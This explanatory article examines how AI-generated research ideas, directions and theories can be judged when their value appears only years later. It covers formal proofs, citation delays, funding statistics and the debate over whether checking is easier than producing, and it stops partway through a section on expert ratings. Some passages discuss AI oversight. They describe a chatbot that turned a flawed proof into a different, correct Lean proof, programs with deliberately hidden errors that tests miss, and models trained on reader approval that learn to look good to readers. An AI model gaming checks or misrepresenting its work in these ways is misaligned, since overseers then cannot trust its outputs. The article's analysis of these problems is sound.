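# Judging AI-generated research ideas, directions and theories whose value appears only years later

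## What makes a research idea good, and when that can be known

Research evaluation means deciding which questions, projects and findings deserve attention and money. Journals, universities and funding bodies do most of it through peer review, in which specialists read a piece of work and give their opinion. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can now write a research proposal in a minute or two, and a user can ask it for a thousand more. No laboratory can carry out a thousand proposals, so people have to choose among them, or build software to do it, before any results exist.

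People choosing among research ideas have no correct answers to check them against. A computer program can pass or fail its tests the same afternoon, but the worth of a research proposal may become clear only over years, as other people work with it. In April 2025 Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, said that top scientists credited its two newest models with good and useful novel ideas. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary on that claim, predicted that the question would not be settled quickly, because "useful" and even "novel" are fuzzy in practice. It also predicted that some experts would call the output of such systems groundbreaking and others would dismiss it as obvious.

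### One proposal at three dates

Here is an invented proposal of the kind a language model writes on request. Language models often state false facts as fluently as true ones. To catch the false ones, a researcher would put each question to the model in five languages, translate the replies into English and compare them, adding a warning where fewer than four agree. The researcher would test the method on 2,000 questions with known answers and could do the work alone in two months.

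A reader today can judge whether a research idea makes sense, estimate its cost, search for earlier papers that used the same method, and guess whether it will work. A year from now, somebody may have tested it and found, for example, that it puts warnings on 70% of a model's wrong replies and 10% of its right ones. That result would show how well the method worked on those questions with that model, but not whether anyone needed it.

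When the model writes the proposal, nobody can tell which of several outcomes will follow. In ten years, the warning might be a standard part of every search engine. Newer models might have stopped making this kind of mistake on their own, leaving the method unnecessary. Or the method might have failed, but an odd pattern in the failures, such as errors that appear in Finnish and never in Spanish, might have led someone to a better account of how models store facts.

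An *idea*, in the narrow sense used here, is a stated problem with a proposed way of attacking it, short enough to read and rate before any work starts. The five-language proposal is an example. A *research direction* is a line of work made up of many ideas and projects, and its value depends on what they achieve together. Using a model's disagreement with itself as a sign of error would be a direction, and it could succeed even if most of the ideas in it failed. A *theory* is a general explanation that yields predictions, for instance that language models store facts separately for each language.

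A *checkable answer* is an output that a fixed procedure can mark right or wrong soon after a person or system produces it. Examples of such procedures are proof checkers in mathematics and unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. A *judgement* is a verdict that someone reaches by weighing reasons because no such procedure is available. Each of the 2,000 test questions has a checkable answer, but the decision to spend two months on them rests on judgement.

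### Proved at once, important perhaps later

The difference is clearest in mathematics, where a machine can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem matters. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematics manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts report progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took about three hours of computing on the scale of its ChatGPT Pro service.

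OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for part of the collection. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument back to the axioms. Reports differ on how much of the collection has such proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 of the solved problems, Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) gives 300 main results, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives about 42%. Since 300 is about 42% of 722, the last two figures probably count manuscripts and the first probably counts problems.

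A theorem with a Lean proof is about as certain as a result can be on its first day, provided that the statement in Lean is the one people care about. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out that a Lean check may not test the written proof. In one of their examples, a user gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put the wrong proof into Lean, the chatbot returned a proof with the right factors, which passed the check.

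The same three mathematicians found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code for a result OpenAI had announced in September on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity with four extra derivatives of the input, but the corresponding Lean code needs five, which makes its result weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

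Without Lean code, no one can know whether a proof is correct until people have checked it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. It amended several more because of mistakes that invalidated their results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, with some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that lack a formal check, Infobae reports.

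Importance takes longer to judge. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and Hindustan Times estimates that mathematicians will probably need years to work out which breakthroughs the release contains. Melissa Lee, the mathematician who wrote the Information Age article, describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and could make no sense of the paper. The reactions she collected range from "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history" to comparisons with excrement. This split is close to the one the RAND commentary had predicted, and it arose among people who would mostly agree on whether one line of a proof follows from the line before.

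A correct solution may also be worth less than it appears. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published an open letter against using open problems to test AI models. They warned that this practice could close lines of inquiry early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Part of an open problem's value comes from what people invent while trying to solve it. If a machine's proof produces none of that, the field gains a theorem but may lose those other benefits. How often this happens is an empirical question that can't be answered from a release only a few weeks old.

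More results followed on October 26, and they show that importance also depends on the audience. OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework beneath much of particle physics. The question of existence has little relevance for many physicists, because the theory's predictions already match the data, but mathematicians care more about it. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page proof for about a month, then released it with assessments after being criticised. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that these assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims. He found few of the new ideas that the subject needs in the released material. An early, hostile reading like this is useful, but it is one specialist's judgement and later work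 could overturn it.

Some results do lead to further work quickly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, published in May 2026, has already done so. OpenAI is describing its own result, but others can look up the later work.

The release is weaker evidence about choosing problems than about solving them, because people had already decided that the problems that had stumped experts for decades were worth attacking. However, some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, those manuscripts are also evidence about *research taste*, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth the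 effort before the results are known.

### True, new, feasible, worth pursuing

People who call a research idea "good" may mean any of four things, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing them. The table shows what each one means for the five-language proposal.

| Property | What one would ask | When an answer can come |
|---|---|---|
| True | Do a model's replies differ across languages more often when they are wrong? | After a trial, and only for the models in it |
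| New | Has anyone published the method before? | Today, in part: a search can find a forerunner but cannot rule one out |
| Feasible | Can one researcher do it in two months with the models available? | Today as an estimate, firmly once someone tries |
| Worth pursuing | Does the expected benefit exceed two months' work? | Today as an estimate; the benefit itself takes years to appear |

Any of these can be present without the others. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Other people had already published those solutions, so the model's literature search was useful but its results were not new. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he knows of no solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

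Even a result that is both true and new can be easy to produce. The sum of two random forty-digit numbers is almost certainly a new result, and anyone can compute it, but nobody has a reason to. The RAND commentary makes the same point about science in general, arguing that it is fairly easy to chain a few well-known facts into a new one but hard to find a new result that is interesting and important.

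Whether an idea is feasible depends on who would carry it out and when. A large company could run a version of the five-language proposal that used every written language and had native speakers check each translation, but a single researcher could not. An idea that was hopeless five years earlier can also become feasible, without changing, because computing power has grown or become cheaper.

An idea is *worth pursuing* if the benefit one can reasonably expect from further work on it, given what is known at the time, outweighs the time and money the work would take. Its *later value* is the difference it actually makes over the years, compared with what would have happened without it. The two can differ because of luck alone. A funder may have chosen well in backing a sensible long shot that yielded nothing, or badly in backing a foolish project that happened to produce a discovery. It takes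 many such choices to tell a good judge from a lucky one, and later value is hard to observe even for a single idea.

### Accepting a theory and working on it

Philosophers of science distinguish between accepting a theory and pursuing it, meaning working on it. The distinction goes back to Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), which defines accepting a theory as treating it "as if it were true" (quoted in Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*). *Scientific Promise* (2026) explains that pursuit does not require strong belief and is justified by the new insights the work may bring. A theory can therefore deserve years of work from people who do not believe it.

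Laudan asked how it could ever be rational to take up a new theory if the standards for accepting theories also governed which ones scientists may work with. Philosophers mostly agree that those standards should be demanding, and a new theory is almost bound to be less tested and less worked out than its established rival. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) quotes the puzzle from a later book of Laudan's and concludes that research would then stay for ever with the best-established theories.

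For most of the nineteenth century, many chemists worked on John Dalton's atomic theory without accepting it. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 2023) cites Edward Frankland, who was willing to use atoms in his research but did not want to be taken for a blind believer in them. A reviewer who scored Dalton's theory only on the probability that atoms existed would have missed why those chemists thought it was worth working on.

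The reasons for pursuing an idea can also be looser than the reasons for believing it. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) argues that analogies, similarities and rules of thumb can reasonably guide a decision about what to work on, though they would be suspect as grounds for belief. Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether an idea is worth pursuing. Laudan's test was the rate at which a theory solves scientific problems, and the paper also lists empirical fertility, conceptual viability and potential coherence, among others. Laudan's test requires a track record, which a language model's new proposal lacks, so it can apply only to the research direction the proposal belongs to.

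Thomas Kuhn's 1977 essay "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" names five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. By fruitfulness he meant that a theory should reveal new phenomena, or unnoticed relations between known ones. Of the five, fruitfulness depends most on the future. Kuhn considered all five to be values rather than rules that dictate a choice. Two scientists may share them and still choose differently, because they weigh them differently or interpret them differently in a particular case. If he is right, some disagreements between competent reviewers don't mean that either reviewer has made an error.

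Some disagreement between reviewers, however, comes from the question they are asked. *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement* (Lichtenstein, 2021) argues that the phrase "theory choice" is ambiguous in several ways. For example, it can refer to judging how successful a theory has been so far or whether it is worth working on. A form that asks reviewers to rate an idea "from 1 to 10 for quality" is ambiguous in the same way. One reviewer might give the five-language proposal a 4 because it will probably fail, and another might give it an 8 because it would take only two months and be useful if it worked, though they may agree on every fact.

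### Why a probably false idea can be the better bet

Nyrup, in a doctoral thesis at Durham University, treats the worth of pursuing a hypothesis as a problem of decision theory, which scores a choice by the probabilities and pay-offs of what may come of it. He builds on Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher, who wrote of an "economy of research" in which hypotheses compete for limited time and money. The simplest version of such a model takes three numbers:

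expected net value = (probability that the idea is right × its value if right) − cost

Suppose idea A has a 60% chance of being right, is worth 10 units if it is, and takes resources worth 2 units to pursue. Its expected net value is 0.60 × 10 − 2 = 4. Idea B has a 5% chance of being right, is worth 200 units if it is, and takes the same resources, so its expected net value is 0.05 × 200 − 2 = 8. Idea B is almost certainly wrong, but its expected net value is twice as high, so a reviewer who ranked the two by plausibility would put them in the wrong order.

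Whoever funds B should expect to lose the 2 units nineteen times out of twenty, so a doctoral student with one project may sensibly prefer A. A funder that can back twenty independent ideas like B spends 40 units and has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95²⁰), with an expected return of 200. B's expected net value of 8 also leaves out what people learn from failure. If a failed attempt were worth 1 unit to other researchers, as a warning or through its data, that value would rise to 8.95.

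This calculation needs numbers that are seldom available. No record of past cases gives the chance that an unprecedented idea is right, and the 200 is a guess about the future. The choice is also most sensitive to the least reliable guesses. If B's chance is 2% instead of 5%, its expected net value falls to 2 and A becomes the better choice. Probably no expert can tell a 2% idea from a 5% one by reading it.

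A funder with money for ten proposals out of a hundred can choose by ranking them, without knowing what each is worth. The ranking can be right even if the estimates behind it are rough. With the other figures unchanged, B stays ahead of A as long as its chance of being right exceeds 3%, or as long as its value if right exceeds 120. A reviewer who could not defend an estimate of 5% may still be able to defend ranking one proposal above another. But a ranking alone doesn't show whether any proposal is worth funding, because a hundred worthless proposals can be ranked too. Rankings are also least reliable among long shots, where a small error in the probability can reverse the order.

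### Tools for measuring a judgement

Because the value of a research idea may appear only years later, evaluators use a *proxy*, something they can measure now that stands in for that value. Examples are an expert's rating and the number of citations a paper has after two years. A proxy is useful to the extent that it moves with what it replaces, and a *correlation* measures this. It is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, about 0 when knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises.

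Suppose reviewers rank five ideas from first to fifth, and ten years later the same ideas, listed in the same order, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth in value. Four of them have moved by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the usual formula gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. With only five ideas, a random order would do at least as well one time in fifteen, so even a high correlation from so few cases is weak evidence.

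*Rater agreement* is how often independent raters prefer the same item of a pair. If two reviewers see 200 pairs of proposals and pick the same one in 120 of them, they agree 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so their agreement is a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. Even high agreement would not show that they are right. According to the RAND commentary, researchers judge one another's work partly by its beauty and by whether the topic is in vogue, so two reviewers can agree because they follow the same fashion.

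An *AI judge* is a language model used to rate or compare outputs, including those of other language models. It costs little to run and is unaffected by fatigue, which makes it attractive when there are thousands of proposals. Researchers can test it as they would a human reviewer, by checking whether its scores agree with experts' judgments or correlate with later outcomes. Agreement with experts is easier to test, but an AI judge that agrees with them may simply reproduce their mistakes.

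Developers train a *reward model* to predict a preference or an outcome, such as which of two proposals a panel would choose, and then use its score to train another model to write proposals that score well. Errors in the proxy do more harm here than when it is used only to choose among existing proposals. If a panel overrated confidently written proposals, a funder who relied on its ratings would make some poor choices, but a model trained on those ratings would learn to write all its proposals confidently.

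## Why later value is hard to observe

Measuring an idea's later value means comparing what happens with the idea to what would have happened without it. Suppose the five-language method for catching false statements works and saves its users 10 units of trouble a year for forty years, or 400 units in total. If another group would have published the same method three years later, the original proposal's later value is only 30 units, because without it users would have lacked the method for just those three years. The value could be negative if the method drew people away from something better they would otherwise have built.

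Evaluators can see what happens with an idea or what happens without it, but not both. Medical researchers have the same problem with a single patient, who either takes a drug or doesn't, and they get around it by giving the drug to a random half of a large group and comparing the two halves. Evaluators of ideas can rarely do this, because ideas differ from one another more than doses of a drug do, and once somebody publishes an idea, the comparison group can read it too.

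### Decades of delay

Some papers get almost no citations for decades and then suddenly get many. Researchers who study citations call them sleeping beauties. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara and colleagues looked for them among 22 million natural and social science papers published over more than a century. Earlier studies had used cut-offs, such as a minimum number of citations, and their results depended on the cut-offs chosen. Ke and colleagues used a single number without cut-offs, the *beauty coefficient* B.

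To calculate B, plot a paper's citations per year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year up to that peak, subtract the actual number of citations from the height of the line, and divide by the actual number (or by 1 if there were none). B is the sum of the results:

B = Σ (line − citations) / max(1, citations)

A paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10, its best year, has a B of 90. The straight line from year 0 to that peak rises by 2 citations a year, so the paper falls below it by 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and these gaps add up to 90. A paper whose citations rose by 2 a year to the same peak would lie exactly on the line and have a B of 0.

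The highest B, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper by the chemist Herbert Freundlich on adsorption, the way dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Its citations took off in 2002. Citations to a 1958 paper on how to make graphite oxide took off in 2007, a few years after physicists had isolated graphene, a material that can be made from it. For the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete, the rise came in 1994. These are extreme cases, but Ke and colleagues found that the values of B fall off smoothly, with no natural cutoff between papers like these and ordinary ones.

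*"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition more or less rare and describes the common pattern, in which well-cited papers receive most of their credit within three to five years. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) recalls his earlier finding that a deeply ignored paper's chance of being recognized drops steeply the longer it has been ignored. An AI-written proposal that has interested nobody after ten years is therefore probably worthless, but a funder who assumed so would miss the few exceptions, some of which matter a great deal.

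Citations sometimes also exaggerate the delay before an idea proves valuable. Another paper near the top of the list, by the statistician Karl Pearson, introduced principal component analysis in 1901 and "awoke" in 2002. By then, statisticians had been using the technique for decades, mostly citing later accounts of it or no source at all. Ke and colleagues warn that comparing B across fields and periods may not be fair, because citation habits differ.

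How long recognition takes depends on whose recognition one counts. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest B, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated B for a large set of papers, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The two values were almost uncorrelated (0.09). A panel of specialists could therefore judge an idea fairly by the needs of their own field and still overlook the people who would end up using it.

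Prizes offer a second way to measure delay, because a committee has to decide that a discovery was important. In *The Nobel Prize delay*, Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) measured the time between a discovery's publication and the prize.

| Field | Prize within 10 years, before 1940 | Prize within 10 years, after 1985 | Prize after more than 20 years, before 1940 | Prize after more than 20 years, after 1985 |
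|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

The average wait for a Nobel Prize has reached about 20 years, according to *Interdisciplinarity* (2018). Peter Higgs and François Englert waited about half a century. They predicted the Higgs particle in the 1960s, physicists at CERN found it in 2012, and they received the prize in 2013.

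It isn't clear why the wait for a Nobel Prize has grown. Becattini and colleagues think that groundbreaking discoveries in fundamental science have become rarer, so committees reach further into the past. They also consider the opposite explanation, that deserving discoveries now outnumber prizes and the winners have to queue. If so, committees may recognise a discovery's value long before they reward it, and the figures overstate how long recognition takes. But the figures also leave out some of the delay. They count only from publication, which omits the years between the first proposal and the result, and the longest waits are missing because the Nobel rules exclude the dead.

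How long recognition takes also depends on the kind of discovery. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) separates phenomena that scientists predicted and then found from phenomena that they came across before they understood them. The Nobel committee took more than twice as long to reward the second kind. Scoring AI systems on discoveries recognised within ten years will therefore tend to favour systems that make definite predictions over systems that find unexplained phenomena, regardless of which discoveries prove more valuable.

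### Credit spread over many ideas

In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that messenger RNA provokes much less of an immune reaction if one of its building blocks is swapped for a modified version. Fifteen years later the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines relied on this finding. They also relied on fatty particles that carry the RNA into cells, and on years of research into the spikes on the surface of coronaviruses.

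Suppose the vaccines are worth 100 units and would have failed if any one of these three advances had been missing. Without the modified building block, all 100 units would be lost, so its later value is 100. The same is true of the fatty particles and the work on the spikes, so the three values add up to 300, although the vaccines are worth only 100. The sum can also be too small. If two laboratories had independently found the modified building block in the same month, removing either discovery alone would change nothing, so each would have a later value of zero.

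Both results follow from the definition. Later values don't add up to the value of the whole, and giving each of the three advances a third of the credit is a convention for sharing rewards. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* calls this the credit assignment problem and says it arises whenever people are to be paid for contributions that build on earlier ones. One of its examples is a group trying to solve a medical case, where each member sees and extends the others' suggestions.

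The cause of a failure is no easier to trace. In a discussion under his essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 people building it do their part correctly. If the product fails, a worker who made one of the connectors may never find out whether the connector was at fault, because finding the faulty part would be a large and expensive separate project. Similarly, people who contributed to a research direction that comes to nothing after eight years may never learn whether their own work was at fault.

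An idea's value can also come entirely from changing what other people try. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of the friendships in a small social group and how the group split. Ke and colleagues report that hardly anyone noticed it for about thirty years. Then Girvan and Newman used Zachary's network to test a method of finding communities in networks, other researchers adopted the same test, and the paper became one of the most striking sleeping beauties in the social sciences. These researchers needed a small network with a known split, and a reviewer in 1977 would have had no reason to credit the paper for providing one.

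Zachary's paper left a trail of citations, but an AI-generated proposal can contribute to a discovery without leaving any record. For example, a proposal might lead a researcher who thinks it is wrong to try the opposite approach and succeed. As people exchange ideas with language models more often, RAND expects that it will be difficult to work out afterwards how much of a discovery, if any, to credit to the model.

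### Ideas that nobody tried

The database used by Ke and colleagues holds about 35 million papers, and the study left out the roughly 13 million that had no recorded citations. Some of these were too recent to have any, and many of the others were probably of little use, but citation data can't be used to distinguish a useless paper from a useful one that nobody read. Proposals that nobody carried out are even harder to judge, because they usually leave no public record.

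It is hard to tell whether somebody is good at choosing research ideas without knowing how the rejected ones would have turned out. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, pays for ten, and four of them succeed. That 40% success rate is impressive if only 5% of the other ninety would have succeeded, but no better than choosing at random if 40% of them would have. The funder can't find out which is true without paying for some of the rejected proposals, preferably a random sample, and few funders want to spend money on work their own reviewers advised against.

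Choosing an idea also changes its chance of success. Suppose an AI judge scores one of two equally good ideas higher for no good reason, and ten teams take up that idea while one team takes up the other. If each team has a 10% chance of making its idea work, independently of the others, the first idea has a 65% chance of success (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and the second has a 10% chance. The judge's record will later show that it usually ranked the successful idea first, even though its scores didn't reflect any difference in quality.

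In the standard model of citations, which Derek de Solla Price introduced, a paper's chance of getting a new citation is proportional to the number it already has, so a small early lead can grow into a large one. Prizes add to this effect. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) notes that a Nobel Prize raises a scientist's standing among colleagues, who then give the winner more credit and citations.

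Attention alone doesn't explain which papers become important. Ke and colleagues simulated the citation history of physics, assuming that papers attract citations in proportion to those they already have. The simulated papers had a much narrower range of B, the measure of delayed recognition, than the real ones, and included none of the extreme cases of late recognition. Some papers evidently become important without an early lead in citations, which is hard to explain unless they contained something worth finding.

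Allocating credit unfairly may be useful to a field. Kleinberg and Oren show in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that a scientific community can be more productive when some research questions bring more credit than they deserve, or when some researchers get too large a share, because credit steers people towards different lines of research. But an evaluator who used that credit to measure the worth of ideas would get the wrong answer.

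### Counting rare successes

Even if all these problems were solved and every idea eventually received a correct verdict, comparing two AI systems would require a large number of ideas from each, because important successes are rare.

Say that 1% of the ideas from system A succeed and 2% of those from system B. B is twice as good, which a funder would certainly want to know. Researchers usually design a trial to meet two standards. At 5% significance, the trial reports a difference between two equally good systems only one time in twenty. At 80% power, it detects the real difference four times out of five. The number of ideas needed from each system is approximately

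n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two standards. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02 this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 ideas from each system, and somebody has to follow every one of them to the end. At two months per idea, the cost of the five-language proposal, the trial would take about 770 years of one person's work.

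A smaller trial would often mislead. With 100 ideas from each system, the expected number of successes would be one for A and two for B. B would have more successes in about 61% of such trials, the two would tie in 21%, and A, the worse system, would have more in the remaining 18%.

The comparison needs so many ideas mainly because successes are rare. If the success rates were 10% and 20%, B would still be twice as good as A, but about 200 ideas from each would be enough. This gives evaluators one reason to measure modest, frequent successes, such as a small improvement on a standard test, instead of the rare ones they care about. The formula also holds only if the ideas succeed or fail independently. Ideas from one language model tend to resemble one another, and if fifty of them rest on the same mistaken assumption, they provide little more evidence than one would.

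A count of successes also leaves out their size. Suppose that 2% of system C's ideas succeed and are worth 10 units each, for an average of 0.2 per idea. Of system D's ideas, 1% are worth 10 units and another 0.1% are worth 1,000, for an average of 1.1, which makes D more than five times as good. But in a trial of 500 ideas, D has a 61% chance of producing none of its large successes, and C will then probably look about twice as good.

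Companies replace their language models within months, so if judging a model's ideas took ten years, the result would describe a system that nobody uses any more.

### Is checking easier than producing?

None of this would matter so much if people could recognise a good idea on sight. Many researchers who hope to hand scientific work to AI systems rely on a general argument that they can, or at least that judging work is easier than doing it. The argument needs three premises:

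1. A checking procedure exists that separates good work from bad.
2. Checking costs less than producing.
3. The check stays reliable when the producer is optimised against it, meaning that training or selection rewards whatever passes.

If all three hold, people can leave the production to machines and do only the checking themselves.

Some problems are clearly hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of Sudoku and the website of a service like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anybody can quickly see whether it works.

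In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, argued that "evaluation is easier than generation" is a very general principle that extends to research. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and customers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers judge their staff with far less effort than the work itself takes, and if they couldn't, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random.

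Leike argues that research is easier to judge than to produce. His example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which once had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. He adds that if judging research were not easier, human science would be in trouble too, because a person who solved a problem could never convince anyone else of the solution.

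The 77% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), mostly by rejecting the same papers. The real committees got about 39% of the way from there to perfect agreement. That is a real signal for 12 hours' work, but the committees were judging finished papers with results, and Leike claims only that his principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. He also names exceptions, such as that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours, and he leaves open whether reviewing a program is easier than writing it if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it.

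In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth replies that people have drawn the principle from a biased sample. The intuition comes from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that many of these problems are hard to solve, but that shows only that checking is easier than producing among problems that are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

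Wentworth thinks the same is true of everyday life. If he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator or the carpet, he would expect to find that it was bad in ways he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't know to look for them. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) applies this to research. A client who doesn't understand the subject can't tell an expert from a confident fool, and won't notice having chosen the fool. Trying again doesn't help if the client sees nothing wrong with the first attempt.

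#### A proof

All three premises hold well for a formal proof. Lean can check one with a tiny fraction of the effort needed to find it. Training a model to pass the check does little harm, because an argument with a gap in it will fail, however persuasive it sounds. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Formalizing an ordinary written proof can also take a great deal of work, which has to be counted as part of checking it.

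#### A program

Tests can check what a program does on particular inputs with little effort, but guaranteeing what it does on every input is harder. Wentworth points out that describing exactly what one wants in a formal language can take as much work as writing the program, or more.

A deliberately hidden error can be much harder to find by testing than an honest mistake. Suppose a program takes a whole number between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1, and somebody tests it on a million random inputs. If a careless programmer has made it fail on one input in a thousand, the tests are practically certain to reveal the error. If a programmer has deliberately made it fail on one secret number, the chance that the tests include that number is about one in 18 trillion. Leike accepts that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones.

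Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose views Wentworth was criticising, replied in the comments that someone who asks for a program that halts doesn't need to be able to judge every program. If it isn't obvious that the program they receive halts, they can ask for a clearer one. And although it is very hard to find a security hole in a large program, it is usually easy to confirm one that somebody else has pointed out. Leike makes the same argument in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he proposes that a second language model look for bugs and people check what it finds.

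Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice cases where this goes wrong, so not having seen any proves little. Christiano replied that people can look for them. He had examined entries from a competition to write harmful code that appears innocent, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. Christiano seems to be right about programs, because running the code can settle a dispute over a bug. But nobody can be sure the second model has pointed out every problem.

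#### A research direction

Researchers can establish the value of a research direction, such as using a model's inconsistent answers as a sign of error, only by pursuing it and seeing what results. Until then, they can only judge how valuable it is likely to be. Even the results don't show what would have happened if nobody had pursued it.

Testing a research direction can also take far more work than proposing it. A language model can describe a direction in a minute, but finding out whether it was worth describing might take dozens of people ten years. Once the research is done, checking its value takes little effort by comparison, since a historian could read up on the results in a month, but by then the funder has already spent the money that the check was supposed to protect.

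*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* accepts that grading research is easier than producing it, but argues that the advantage may be small. Its example is a 2021 dispute between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance. Onlookers were confused about who was right, and the essay predicts that readers of AI-written research will be similarly confused by reasonable points that they can't assess. Research is easier to judge when there is already a way to measure its results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that it is hard to measure whether automating research speeds up the field as a whole, and they set AI systems to work on faults that public tests already measure.

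Optimisation does the most damage here because mistakes take so long to surface. If a model learns from tests, it may write a program that passes them but doesn't work, and users will complain within weeks. If it learns from readers' approval of its research directions, complaints may never come, or may come only after several more generations of models have learned from the same approval.

Christiano's remedy still helps with part of the problem. A second model can generate objections that a reader can confirm in an afternoon, such as that an earlier paper tried the same approach or that the plan needs data nobody has. It can also generate the objection that nobody will need the results in ten years. That may be the most important thing to know about the proposal, but the reader can't confirm it when judging the proposal.

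## How experts and AI judges rate ideas on reading them

Funders can't wait ten years to find out whether anybody needed a result, so they ask experts to read proposals and score them. The score measures *perceived promise*, which is what a reader thinks of an idea before anyone has tried it. Anyone who relies on these scores should know whether readers agree with one another and whether the ideas they like turn out better than the others. Researchers know much more about agreement because they can measure it in weeks.

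### What readers reward

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared human and AI ideas without telling readers which were which. The human ideas came from 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid each researcher $300 to write one idea within ten days and promised another $1,000 for each of the five best. The researchers chose from seven topics, such as making language models more factual or better at mathematics. For every human idea, a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated one on the same topic.

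The system looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic and dropped near-duplicates, which left about 200 per topic, or about 5%. The model then picked the best by comparing them in pairs. Because the model was an imperfect judge, one of the researchers also picked 49 AI ideas by hand. The two selections had 17 ideas in common. Two random selections would have shared only two or three, so the selections agreed to some extent, but most of the ideas in them were different.

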